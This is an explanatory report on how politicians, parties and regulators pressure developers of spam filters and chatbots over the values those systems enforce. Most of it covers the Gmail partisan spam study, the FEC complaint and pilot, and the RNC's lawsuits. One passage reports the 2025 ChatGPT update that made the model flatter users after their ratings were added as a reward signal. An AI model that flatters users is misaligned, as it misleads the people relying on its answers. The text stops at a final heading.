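# How Political Actors Pressure AI Developers over the Values Their Systems Enforce

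## How an AI system comes to enforce values, and who objects

Spam filters, chatbots and news summarisers sort, rank and describe people who often did not ask for it. The company that builds or runs such a system (its developer or provider) tries to make it behave in certain ways and follow certain values, which together are the system's alignment target. Politicians, publishers and governments that dislike the results have tried to change that target through complaints, lawsuits, official threats and purchasing rules.

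Email spam filtering is a simple case. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) subscribed 102 new accounts to the mailing lists of candidates from both parties during the 2020 US election. In accounts that nobody had touched, Gmail sent 67.6% of the right-wing candidates' mail to spam and 8.2% of the left-wing candidates' mail. Outlook and Yahoo sent a larger share of the left-wing candidates' mail to spam. Republican campaigns and Google fought over the Gmail gap for years.

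According to the Missouri Attorney General's press release *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini put Donald Trump last when asked to "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". Andrew Bailey, then the attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to demand an explanation.

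An AI system can acquire values that its developer never wrote down. A filter can produce such a gap without a rule about Republicans, and a chatbot can produce such a ranking even if nobody at the company wrote down a view of Trump.

### Where the values come from

One way an AI system can come to enforce values is through its developer's definition of a mistake. Iqbal and colleagues point out that earlier researchers defined spam by features such as indiscriminate sending, whereas Google defines it as whatever the user does not want. Campaign email can be spam under Google's definition but not the earlier one, because a recipient who signed up for it may still not want the fourth message of the day.

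A filter can only estimate the probability that a user wants a message. Suppose a message is unwanted with probability *p*, hiding a wanted message does the user harm *a*, and delivering an unwanted one does harm *b*. Hiding the message then has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*a*, and delivering it has an expected harm of *pb*, so hiding does less expected harm whenever *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If losing a wanted message is nine times as bad as receiving an unwanted one, the threshold is 0.9. If the two are equally bad, it drops to 0.5, and far more campaign mail disappears. Real filters are more complicated, and the email services do not disclose how theirs work, but this simplified version shows that somebody has to choose *a* and *b*, even though party politics is not part of the calculation. The calculation also leaves out the campaign's own loss, in donations or votes, unless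 the provider includes it.

People do not agree on what would count as a wrong answer to the ranking question. Bailey's office thought the ranking should be based on policy towards Israel, including the move of the US embassy to Jerusalem, but others would consider different things. Any chatbot that answers has to weigh these considerations, and how it weighs them comes mostly from its training.

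Developers train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In post-training, the developer turns this base model into an assistant, usually by having it imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then rewarding the answers that raters prefer.

Researchers disagree about whether pre-training or post-training matters more for a model's politics. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that the training data of open-source models leaned left and that the stances in the data correlated strongly with those of the models, in most cases even before post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, concluded nearly the opposite about geopolitics. They gave seven openly available models, before and after post-training,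 short accounts of a clash between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. In six of the seven, post-training moved the answers in the direction one would expect from the maker's country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds of favouring China to about 18 to 1.

That last figure is striking, but Qwen was also the only model to end up clearly pro-China. The sample was only seven small models, and Bladon and Bent concede that the base models may have leanings that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal. One team measured left–right opinion and the other measured favouritism between countries, so both may be right.

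Within post-training, the example answers seem to have the most influence on a model's values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) trained the same Llama 3 model on two popular datasets and tracked its stance on immigration. With a dataset of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38. With a synthetic set of task instructions, the probability of a neutral answer barely changed, while that of a pro-immigration answer rose by 0.15. The later rating stage usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets expressed nearly the same values. Ratings did shift the model when the researchers built a dataset with a clear contrast in values. A developer can therefore deliberately change a model's political stance in post-training.

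The ratings also introduce values of their own. People cannot score millions of answers, so developers often train a reward model, an automated rater that imitates human preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data but from different base models. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", one gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the other to variants of "Freedom". Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, relies partly on written principles instead. During training, the model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers (Fortune, 2026).

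A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. Anthropic calls its version a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the text as a target, usually up to three months ahead of the models' behaviour. Much of the Model Spec sets out which instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list five levels of instruction, which are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules apply whatever anyone says. Objectivity, the principle closest to the ranking dispute, is a default that a user can override only with an explicit instruction. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model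 Spec* (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

In these documents, both companies openly allow for outside constraints. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's more specific guidelines may reflect commercial viability, legal constraints or reputation. One of the three goals at the start of OpenAI's Model Spec is to maintain the company's "license to operate".

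Two further layers are outside the trained model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Output filters are checks that can block or replace an answer after the model produces it.

### What can change overnight

An engineering mistake at OpenAI shows how much longer some of these layers take to change than others. In late April 2025 the company released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, partly because it had added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Producing a new version takes longer because every personality update needs fresh post-training, and OpenAI had made five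 major updates in the year since the model's launch.

The prompt edit changed a few sentences. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows the old text, which included the line "you adapt to the user's tone and preference", next to the new one. A provider can adjust a spam threshold or an output filter about as quickly. Changing what a model learned in pretraining takes far longer, because it generally means building a new base model.

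If a company changes an answer within a day of a complaint, it has most likely edited a prompt or a filter, or gone back to an older model. It can undo the change just as fast, and outsiders may never see it. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, but most other laboratories do not, according to Lawfare, a site on law and security. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in its own products to compromise objectivity on purpose. Without the prompts, outsiders can check that promise only by testing the answers.

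### Who has a contract and who does not

A third party, the deployer, often sits between the developer and the user. It offers someone else's model to its own customers and can add instructions to it. A bank with a help chatbot built on an OpenAI model is a deployer. Confusingly, OpenAI calls these business customers "developers", while Anthropic calls them "operators". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the specification and trains the models, its business customers direct applications within those limits, and users direct the work within what both allow.

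The campaign and the president do not appear in that scheme. They are affected parties, people or bodies that the system judges or describes, whether or not they use it. Askell and colleagues account for such parties by separating Claude's "principals", whose instructions the model should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests it should give weight to. A politician whom a user asks about is normally a third party and has no authority to instruct the model.

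Affected parties often have no standing in contract law either. Users accept terms of service, and deployers pay for access under an agreement. But Gmail's agreement is with the person who receives the mail, and a candidate who writes to that person is not a party to it. Similarly, the chatbots could rank Trump whether or not he had an account with them. People in this position have no contract to enforce or subscription to cancel. Even a small remedy, such as moving a message out of the spam folder, is available only to the recipient.

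Some affected parties are also the developer's customers. A campaign may use Gmail for its own office, but that contract covers only its own mailbox, not its supporters'. A government can be both an affected party and a very large customer, which gives it far more bargaining power than a candidate has. Everyone else has to find another way to get the developer to listen.

### From grievance to effect

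These disputes tend to follow five steps. Someone has a grievance, gathers evidence for it, and finds a lever, meaning a way to make refusal damaging for the developer. The developer then responds, and the system's behaviour either changes or stays the same.

The opening cases differ most at the evidence step. Iqbal and colleagues counted 318,108 emails over five months. Bailey's press release relies on one question, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Researchers deal with this by repeating their tests. Bhatia and colleagues averaged five answers to each question, and Bladon and Bent swapped the order of the two countries in every story, in case a model favoured whichever came first. A complaint based on a single answer may still be right, but one answer cannot show that a chatbot tends to respond that way.

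Models fail to follow their developers' announced policies more often than one might expect. OpenAI lists several reasons why its models fall short of the Model Spec: training lags behind the text, training sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, and a model that gives the right outputs in training can still behave differently in new situations. An edited specification is therefore good evidence that a developer responded to pressure, but it does little to show that the model's behavior changed.

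A company that expects political pressure may change its system before anyone exerts any. This is called anticipatory compliance, and it is the hardest kind of influence to document.

Public argument tends to blur binding laws, informal threats and ordinary complaints. They differ in force, depending on what happens if the developer refuses. If a statute or court order requires the change, a court can impose a penalty. If an official has only hinted at using some power, nothing happens until the official acts, and the official must then win. Informal pressure of this sort on a private company over what it carries or says is called jawboning. If a newspaper, candidate or customer complains, the developer risks losing some goodwill or sales. A lawsuit is only a claim that the law binds the developer until it ends in a judgment or settlement.

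Bailey's letters show how hard it can be to separate legal enforcement from political pressure. He cited the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, a binding law that lets the attorney general investigate deceptive business practices, and said the chatbots' conduct "may very well violate Missouri law". A court would have to decide whether the act covers a ranking of presidents. The companies received a demand for records, backed by a possible legal claim. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* called it a "pressure campaign", which seems fair.

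### Did the pressure work?

Those who put pressure on a developer want credit for any change that follows, and the developer would usually prefer to present the change as its own idea, so both have reasons to get the cause wrong. A claim that pressure worked needs evidence that the timing fits, that someone in a position to know has given the pressure as a reason, and that the rival explanations fail.

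Timing is the easiest evidence to show and the weakest. The change has to come after the developer learned of the pressure, or at least after it had grounds to expect some. But developers make changes so often that some update will follow almost any threatening letter within a few weeks. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and again in August and October 2026, and it updated its models more often than that.

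A stated reason is stronger evidence, particularly in an internal email or sworn testimony. Public explanations tend to be vague. OpenAI says that most revisions of its Model Spec come from public feedback, problems it finds internally, changes in its policies, and new products. It could truthfully attribute a revision prompted by an attorney general's letter to public feedback or a policy change.

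Most claims that political pressure changed a system are hard to establish because something else could explain the change. Iqbal and colleagues found that Gmail marked a larger share of both parties' campaign mail as spam in weeks when more of it arrived. Campaigns send much less mail after an election, so the spam rate could fall that winter and look like a concession from Google even if nobody there had changed the filter. For chatbots, the usual alternative explanations are a new model, complaints from ordinary users, and chance variation between answers. The best check is to ask the same questions many times, before and after the change, of both the pressured company's chatbot and a competitor's that nobody had threatened. If both shift alike, the threat probably did not cause the change. If only the timing fits, the evidence shows only that the change came after the pressure.

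## Republican campaigns and the Gmail spam filter, 2020 to 2023

During the 2020 US election, several candidates complained that email services were hiding their messages from subscribers. Iqbal and colleagues, computer scientists at North Carolina State University, tested the claim and posted their results online on 31 March 2022. By the start of July the Republican Party had taken the study to a federal agency, Republican senators had introduced a bill to restrict spam filters, and Google had offered to let campaigns bypass its own.

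### What the study measured

The team subscribed its 102 accounts to the mailing lists of 236 candidates: Joe Biden, Donald Trump, 78 candidates for the Senate and 156 for the House. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 126 to 110, partly because the script that filled in the sign-up forms could not get past some sites' CAPTCHAs. Each account received about 20 emails a day between 1 July and 30 November 2020.

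The researchers used 34 accounts on each of Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, leaving 22 untouched and using the other 12 to imitate different kinds of users. The Gmail spam rates given earlier, 67.6% for Republican mail and 8.2% for Democratic mail, come from the untouched accounts and differ by 59.4 percentage points. Outlook marked most campaign mail as spam, including 95.8% of Democratic mail and 75.4% of Republican mail. Yahoo also marked Democratic mail as spam more often, by 14.2 points. Gmail's spam rate for Republican mail rose as the election approached, while its rate for Democratic mail stayed below 15%. The age, sex and ethnicity the researchers invented for the account holders made no difference.

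A raw gap like this might only mean that the two parties write different kinds of email. The ideal test would compare what happened to identical messages from both parties, but no campaign would send them. Iqbal and colleagues instead used propensity score matching, a statistical method for finding comparable cases in data that researchers could not randomise.

For Gmail, the researchers used a model to estimate the probability that an email came from a Republican given its features *X*, written *e* = Pr(Republican | *X*). They then paired each Republican email with a Democratic one whose score differed by at most a fifth of the standard deviation of all the scores, and dropped Republican emails that had no such match. This left two sets of emails that looked alike on the chosen features, and the researchers compared their spam rates.

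They did this seven times. One round used ten features of the emails' form, including word count, reading difficulty, capital letters, links, images and whether the subject line started with "Re:". The other six each used the vocabulary of one group of topics, such as fundraising or voter mobilisation. In most rounds the Gmail gap barely changed. In two of the topic rounds it shrank by about 17 and 16 points but stayed above 40 points. The gap shrank because Gmail had sent nearly all Republican emails about Lindsey Graham, South Carolina and the "radical left" to spam, and Democrats had written too few emails on those subjects to match them.

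So length, formatting and topic explain little of the gap. But matching can only balance the features researchers include, and they could not see several that matter. The published version of the paper lists three: how many emails each campaign sent in total, how long the campaign had been active, and how many users had marked a given email as spam. The Republican National Committee attached that version to its complaint, *Illegal In-Kind Contributions Made by Google to Biden For President* (2022).

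Google (2022) criticized the study in its reply to that complaint, with mixed success. It objected that 34 accounts were too few to represent 1.5 billion users. This objection is weak because the 22 untouched Gmail accounts all received similar mail and Gmail treated them similarly. Google also objected that the researchers had not examined whether senders authenticated their mail. But the published paper reports that no email failed SPF or DKIM, two standard checks that a message comes from the sender it names, and that only 0.23% failed a third, DMARC.

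Google's argument about the senders' domains was stronger. It replied that one badly configured domain can send all or nearly all of a sender's mail to spam. The study's headline rates count messages, so a few prolific campaigns with technical problems or poor reputations could shift a whole party's rate. The 318,108 emails came from 236 candidates, so they contain much less independent information than the total suggests. The two parties also relied on partly different mailing firms. Four firms sent over 80% of the Republican emails and four sent over 80% of the Democratic ones, but only two firms were in both groups. Iqbal and colleagues thought a filter was highly unlikely to penalise such large firms, which is a reasonable assumption, but they did not test it.

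### What happened when users gave feedback

The remaining 12 accounts on each service split into three groups of four. From August, one group read every email. From mid-September, another group moved everything in the inbox to spam every five days, and the last group moved everything in spam to the inbox. To see whether these habits changed the partisan gap, the team calculated a bias index:

BI = |*L*₂ − *R*₂| / |*L*₁ − *R*₁|

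*L* and *R* are the percentages of left-wing and right-wing mail that went to spam. The subscript 1 marks the untouched accounts and 2 the accounts with an active user. An index of 1 means the gap stayed the same, and 0 means it disappeared. Reading the mail left Gmail's index at about 1, but the other two habits changed it substantially.

| What the user did | Left-wing mail in spam | Right-wing mail in spam | Gap in points | Bias index |
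|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% | 59.4 | 1 |
| Moved inbox mail to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% | 29.7 | 0.50 |
| Moved spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.34% | 5.34 | 0.09 |

The index needs careful interpretation, because there is little room for a gap when almost all mail reaches the inbox. Users who moved inbox mail to spam were also mostly rejecting Democratic mail, because Gmail had already sent most Republican mail to spam, and this explains part of the fall to 0.50. Still, Gmail's filter clearly responded to users' choices, while Outlook's barely did. When users moved mail out of Outlook's spam folder, its spam rates fell by only 5 points for the left and 8.3 points for the right, which slightly widened its gap.

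Google attributed the whole dispute to user feedback, but these results support that explanation only indirectly. A user's own clicks can change how a filter treats that user's mail, and the clicks of millions of other people can change how it treats a sender's mail everywhere. The experiment tested the effect of a user's own clicks. The 59.4-point gap appeared in accounts whose owners had never clicked on anything, so their own feedback cannot have caused it, though other people's might have. Iqbal and colleagues raise the possibility that some voters marked campaign mail as spam and the services applied that feedback to everyone else's mail.

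People report mail as spam because they get too much of it or never signed up for it, as well as out of partisan hostility. A party whose campaigns bought more address lists could therefore collect more spam reports even if nobody objected to its politics. Only Google could see how often real users had reported each campaign.

### The complaint and the bill

On 26 April 2022, the Republican National Committee and the party's Senate and House campaign committees cited the study in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces campaign finance law. Federal law bars corporations from contributing to federal candidates. A service that a company gives away or sells below its usual price can count as an "in-kind" contribution. The committees argued that Google had made such a contribution to Biden and other Democrats by sending Republican emails to spam.

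They argued in their complaint that there were "only two conceivable explanations": either Google's filter was much worse than its competitors', or Google was favouring one party. They dismissed user feedback as an explanation, saying the study had tested it and still found a gap. But the study had tested only the effect of a user's own clicks and had no data on other users' clicks.

The most quotable number in the Republican National Committee's complaint, that Gmail marked Republican emails as spam at "more than an 820% higher rate", was also wrong. Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic ones as spam, so the Republican rate was 8.2 times the Democratic rate, or about 720% higher. The choice of measure matters more than this error. Gmail delivered 91.8% of Democratic emails and 32.4% of Republican ones, a ratio of 2.8 to 1. By the same measure, Outlook favoured Republicans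 by almost 6 to 1, since it delivered 24.6% of their emails and 4.2% of the Democrats'. The complaint, which compared the shares marked as spam, put Outlook's disparity at about 27%. Percentage points are probably the fairest comparison, and Gmail's gap of 59.4 points was nearly three times Outlook's 20.4, which is large enough to need an explanation.

The day after the filing, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and accused the company of "dictating the outcomes of an election", according to a timeline that the petition site Civic Shout published in opposition to Google's later plan. On 16 June a group of Republican senators introduced the Political BIAS Emails Act. According to Axios' *Leave campaign emails in spam, FEC commenters demand* (2022), the bill would have required platforms to disclose how their filters worked and banned them from sending campaign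 email to spam unless the user had asked for that. It had 28 Republican cosponsors and no Democratic ones when Civic Shout wrote its comment. Republicans controlled neither chamber of Congress in 2022, so the bill was mainly a warning about what they might do after the November elections.

Muhammad Shahzad, one of the researchers, objected to how politicians were using the study. He told the Washington Post that "Gmail isn't biased like the way it's being portrayed" and that people should consider all of the findings. The paper reports "no reason to believe that there were deliberate attempts" to influence voters.

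### How the pilot worked

On 1 July, 15 days after the senators introduced their bill, Google (2022) asked the FEC for an advisory opinion, a ruling on whether a planned activity is legal. Google wanted to run a free pilot for political senders through January 2023. It needed the FEC's approval because special treatment for campaigns might count as an illegal contribution under the rule that the Republican committees had cited against the filter.

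Three kinds of FEC-registered committee could join, regardless of party: candidates' official committees, party committees, and leadership PACs, which are funds that politicians use to support other candidates. Businesses, charities and other political groups stayed under the ordinary filter. A committee had to apply from the email address on its FEC registration and give its FEC number, so that Google could check its identity. It also had to authenticate its mail, include a one-click unsubscribe link in every message, act on opt-outs within 24 hours and let Google scan all its links.

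Once Google accepted a committee, the committee's mail would skip normal spam detection. The first message to each user would arrive in the inbox, where Google would prominently ask whether the user wanted more. The mail would keep arriving there unless the user declined, then or later, after which Gmail would send it to the user's spam folder. Google would still check the mail for phishing, malware and illegal content.

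Participants would also learn what share of their mail reached inboxes. Google first offered a rough range, then changed it to a percentage the day before the FEC voted.

Gmail would stop estimating whether each user wanted email from committees in the pilot and would deliver it to the inbox unless the user objected. One user's objection would no longer help keep a committee's email out of other users' inboxes. This would close most of the partisan gap among participating senders whatever its cause, so Google could answer the complaint without establishing that cause.

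### Two drafts with opposite answers

The commissioners had two draft opinions before them on 11 August 2022. Draft A, the FEC's *AO 2022-14 (Google LLC)* (2022), would allow the pilot, while Draft B, the FEC's *Draft AO 2022-14 (Google LLC) Draft B* (2022), would forbid it as an illegal in-kind contribution. Both relied on the same few earlier cases.

In 1996 the FEC had refused to let CompuServe, an early online service, give candidates free accounts that other customers paid for. In 2004 it had let Meetup, a website for arranging local gatherings, offer candidates the same free basic service it offered everyone. Under Draft A, Google's pilot resembled Meetup's offer. Gmail filters everyone's email for free, so campaigns in the pilot would get a modified free service, not a discount on a paid one.

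Draft A also argued that Google had commercial reasons for the pilot, namely to protect its brand and to collect data for improving Gmail. The precedent was Microsoft, which in 2018 had won approval to give political customers free extra account security, for similar reasons.

Draft B answered that the FEC had never approved a free, enhanced service for political committees alone. Meetup's service was open to anyone, and Microsoft's offer had included non-profit organisations and vendors as well as campaigns. Google had said it might later extend the pilot to charities, government agencies and senders of class-action notices, but had not committed to this. Draft B also treated the senders as the real beneficiaries, since they would gain access to inboxes that other bulk mailers could not get. The CompuServe opinion had already established that a service can still be a contribution when the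 company providing it benefits commercially.

Draft B seems to have the better argument on exclusivity. Draft A depended on Google treating all similar senders alike, yet Google's own list of possible later participants suggests that other senders were similar enough to count. Draft A is more persuasive on price, because it is hard to value an exemption that nobody sells. The FEC's final text, *Advisory Opinion 2022-14* (2022), adopted Draft A's reasoning but barred Google from relying on it if Google ever charged other bulk senders for better filtering.

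The motion passed four to one. ABC 17 News' *Political campaign emails can bypass Google's spam filters* reported that Dara Lindenbaum, a Democrat, reluctantly joined the three Republican commissioners because she thought the law permitted the pilot, though she shared the public's objections. Shana Broussard, another Democrat, abstained, according to The Hill's *Google gets FEC approval to let campaign emails bypass spam filters*. Ellen Weintraub, the third Democrat, voted against the motion. She said an offer open only to political committees sounded like "the classic definition of an in-kind contribution", as Engadget's *FEC says Google can let political campaigns dodge Gmail's spam filters* reported.

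### Did the pressure produce the pilot?

A footnote in Draft B cited Hawley's letter and a press release about the senators' bill as signs that politics may have influenced Google's proposal. The timing fits, but the similar content is better evidence. The pilot exempted campaign mail from spam filtering unless a user objected, as the senators wanted. They had also asked platforms to disclose more about filtering, and the pilot gave campaigns figures on their email delivery.

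Google also came close to citing the pressure as a reason. In its request, it described the pilot as one way to "address concerns about Google's approach on Gmail spam filtering" and keep them from harming the brand, but it did not say who was concerned. After the vote, spokesperson José Castañeda referred to "concerns from bulk senders".

Google's lawyer, Claire Rajan, gave a blander account at the meeting, saying that Google was "constantly iterating" and looking for ways to improve its products, according to Axios' *FEC OKs Google plan to keep campaign emails out of spam folders*. Her statement is weak evidence against political influence, because Google's legal case depended on its reasons being commercial, and telling the commissioners that it was giving in to senators would have put the pilot at risk.

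Google said it started with campaigns because it could check their identities against FEC records and because they were about to send a great deal of mail before the midterm elections. Those reasons explain why it chose campaigns, but not why it wanted to test an exemption from its filter that summer. Republican pressure is the most likely explanation, although the evidence comes from Google's public filings and statements, not internal records.

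The FEC's reasoning also narrows the difference between commercial and political motives. One reason it accepted was that the coming elections and public scrutiny of the participants raised particular risks for Google's reputation. If criticism from politicians can damage a brand, a company that gives politicians what they want to stop the criticism is acting commercially.

### Who objected

The Congressional Research Service's *Campaign Finance Policy and Email Spam Filtering* (2022) counted more than 2,600 public comments on Google's plan. Many came from private citizens who opposed it and were fed up with political email, and those comments contained little discussion of policy. People who write to the FEC about spam are not a representative sample of Gmail users, but they raised practical problems that Google's request had not fully answered.

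The most common complaint in one batch of comments, the FEC's *AO 2022-14 (Google LLC) 215 individual comments* (2022), was about consent. Several people wanted campaigns to reach the inbox only if the recipient had opted in. Others explained that opting out one sender at a time would not help much because campaigns share addresses, so a single donation can bring mail from candidates all over the country. One commenter had given to several Democrats in 2020, received a lot of mail from strangers and was grateful that Gmail had caught it. Another had an address that other people often entered by mistake, which brought in thousands of messages a month. Some compared the plan to the exemption for political calls in the national Do Not Call list, which they considered a failure.

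The Democratic National Committee also objected, warning in *AO 2022-14 (Google LLC) Organizational comment from DNC* (2022) that the pilot would expose donors to more deceptive solicitations. If the study's figures still held, most Democratic mail was already reaching Gmail inboxes, so an exemption would help Republicans far more. The Washington Examiner's *DNC opposes Gmail spam filtering bow to GOP* noted that the Democrats' memo did not mention their own mail getting caught. This doesn't make the warning about deceptive fundraising wrong, but each party's position on the filter aligned with its own interests.

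The pilot also didn't satisfy the people who had demanded action. Republican Senator Steve Daines welcomed the extra transparency but said that the pilot "won't fix the underlying issue", according to *Republicans Knock Google Pilot Program to Remove Gmail Leftist Spam Bias*, an article on the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters. Daines had a point, since the pilot left the general filter unchanged and helped only the committees that signed up.

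### The complaint fails and the pilot ends

Google had launched the pilot by October 2022. More than 100 political committees took part, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023), out of a much larger number that could have applied. The Republican National Committee did not join. It had said the program did not go far enough, and in October it sued Google instead.

The FEC dismissed the party's complaint on 10 January 2023 (Matter Under Review, or MUR, #7991). The commissioners, including all three Republicans, voted 6–0 that there was "no reason to believe" Google had broken the law. The FEC investigates a complaint only if it finds reason to believe the law was broken.

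In *MUR 7991* (2023), the FEC based its reasoning on Google's purpose. A contribution is something of value that a person gives to influence a federal election. Even if the study proved that the filter hurt Republicans more, it would not show that Google meant to influence an election, and a commercial service can benefit one candidate without becoming a contribution. The FEC had already applied this rule to complaints about content moderation at Twitter, Facebook and Google. It accepted that Google filtered spam to make Gmail more useful and safer, and it found that the study suggested only a correlation between a sender's party and the likelihood of an email landing in spam.

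The commissioners also cited their own advisory opinion, which had found that Google was modifying the filter for commercial reasons. They thought this made it more likely that the filter itself was commercial. This is the weakest part of the analysis, because Google's motive for exempting campaigns in 2022 offers very little evidence of why its filter treated the parties differently in 2020.

The dismissal did not settle whether the filter was fair. The FEC remarked that Google had not explained "with any specificity" why the two parties' mail had fared so differently. Because the case ended before an investigation, Google never had to produce the user reports or sender reputations that might have explained the difference. The party had chosen a law that required it to prove Google's intentions, but its main evidence was a study that reported no reason to suspect the difference was deliberate.

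The pilot ended on 31 January 2023, three weeks after the dismissal. Google had proposed a January end date the previous July, and the party's lawsuit was still pending, so the timing does not show that Google dropped its concession because the legal threat had passed. Axios reported that the company was considering its next steps.

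## The Gmail dispute after the pilot: court losses, an FTC warning and a new program

The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in federal court in California in October 2022, while the pilot was still running. It alleged that Gmail had sent the committee's messages to spam for a short period each month from February to September that year. The RNC lost at every stage, but Google still stopped using an outside blocklist that had caught Republican fundraising links, and in 2026 it opened a new program for political senders.

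### Two dismissals

Google's first defence was Section 230, a federal law that protects online services when they act in good faith to block material they consider objectionable. In 2023 Judge Daniel Calabretta accepted that marketing email can count as "objectionable" even if the recipient once asked for it, according to Techdirt's *Judge Laughs GOP's Laughable 'Google Spam Bias' Lawsuit Right Out Of Court*. He thought the question of good faith was a "close case" but found that the RNC had not alleged enough to suggest bad faith, Axios reported.

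The RNC tried again, now alleging that the diversions had stopped once it sued, even though it sent more email before the November election, and that Google's own data put the RNC's spam rate within the recommended limits. Goldman's *Court Blows Up Gmail's Section 230 Protection* explains that in July 2024 Calabretta rejected the Section 230 defence but dismissed the case anyway, because the RNC had not described anything that California law forbids. The dismissal was "with prejudice", according to Courthouse News' *GOP suit against Google tossed*, so the RNC could only appeal.

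### Why the appeal failed

In *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the dismissal on 16 January. At this stage a court considers only whether the alleged conduct, if it happened, would break the law, so the judges did not need to decide whether the filter was biased. The ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, and it does not mention Section 230.

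The RNC's first claim treated Google as a common carrier, a business such as a railway that offers to carry "persons, property, or messages" for the public. The judges doubted that this law fits email, but they rejected the claim even assuming it does. A carrier owes its duties to people who set out to use its carriage service. The RNC's biggest problem was that it did not send its mail through Gmail. Google provides filtering as a service to the people who receive the mail.

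The discrimination claim, under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by businesses, failed for much the same reason. People who have never done business with an online company can sue under the act only if they visited its site intending to use the service and encountered discriminatory terms there. The RNC alleged none of this, so the judges did not have to decide whether the act protects political affiliation.

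A third claim, negligent interference with business relations, depended on whether Google owed the RNC a duty of care despite having no contract with it. The judges accepted that harm to the RNC was arguably foreseeable. But Google's dealings with its users were not meant to benefit the RNC, and the RNC had said little about how much money it lost or whether Google's conduct caused the loss. The judges also reasoned that a duty of care "would risk deterring beneficial spam filtering activity", and that this risk outweighed the limited harm alleged.

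The simplified filter described earlier shows why. Its threshold for hiding mail was 0.9 because losing a wanted message was nine times as bad as showing an unwanted one. If Google also had to pay senders for wanted messages that it hid, losing one might become 19 times as bad. The threshold would then rise to 0.95, and a message with a 94% chance of being unwanted would reach the inbox.

The RNC sought a court order against Google under California's Unfair Competition Law. The request failed because such an order requires a threat of continuing misconduct, and the RNC itself had said that the diversions stopped in October 2022. That same fact was probably its best evidence that Google had acted deliberately. The last claim, intentional interference with business relations, required an act that some other law already prohibits, and the RNC had no such act to point to once its other claims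 had failed.

Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, welcomed the result and said the evidence of partisan bias was not credible. The judges held only that the RNC could not use these laws against Google, whether or not the filter was biased.

### The FTC chairman's letter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts for consumers, including Gmail's users, so it does not have the RNC's problem. Axios reported that the Republican campaign committees for the House and Senate asked the FTC in May 2025 to investigate Gmail. On 28 August, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to Sundar Pichai that Alphabet, Google's parent company, might be breaking the law.

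Ferguson's letter, which the FTC (2025) posted online, relied mainly on a New York Post story from 13 August. According to the story, Gmail was flagging emails as dangerous if they linked to WinRed, the main Republican fundraising site, but not if they linked to ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. Ferguson also cited a public comment from the two campaign committees and the RNC's pending appeal. In a footnote, he pointed to a leaked video of executives upset by Donald Trump's election in 2016 as a sign of employees' political preferences.

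This evidence was thin. Reason's *Donald Trump's Antitrust Enforcers Continue Their Harassment Campaign Against Google* (2025) examined each item. The committees' comment said only 30% of the Senate committee's emails reached the primary inbox, but it gave no source and no Democratic figure for comparison. The RNC's decision to appeal did not show that Gmail was biased. The Post's story drew on a memo and a video from Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. In the video, Gmail put a warning on one of two nearly identical emails, but both reached the inbox, and they linked to Google documents that contained the WinRed and ActBlue links.

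Ferguson's letter relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a claim that matters to consumers and would probably mislead reasonable ones. Ferguson wrote that people expect to hear from their chosen candidates, but did not point to any statement by Google that had misled them. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefits outweigh. The injury is plausible, since people may miss messages they want or lose a chance to donate. But Gmail users can check their spam folders and move messages out, and in the 2022 study doing so nearly closed the partisan gap. The benefits of filtering, which weighed against the RNC in the Ninth Circuit, would also favor Google here.

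Ferguson could put pressure on Google without winning on any of these points. He warned in the letter that conduct inconsistent with the act "could lead to an FTC investigation and potential enforcement action", but he did not announce one. Google spokesperson Jenn Crider told Axios that the filters use objective signals, such as how often people mark an email as spam, and treat all senders alike. Crider added that Google would review the letter and "look forward to engaging constructively".

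### Why Gmail flagged WinRed links

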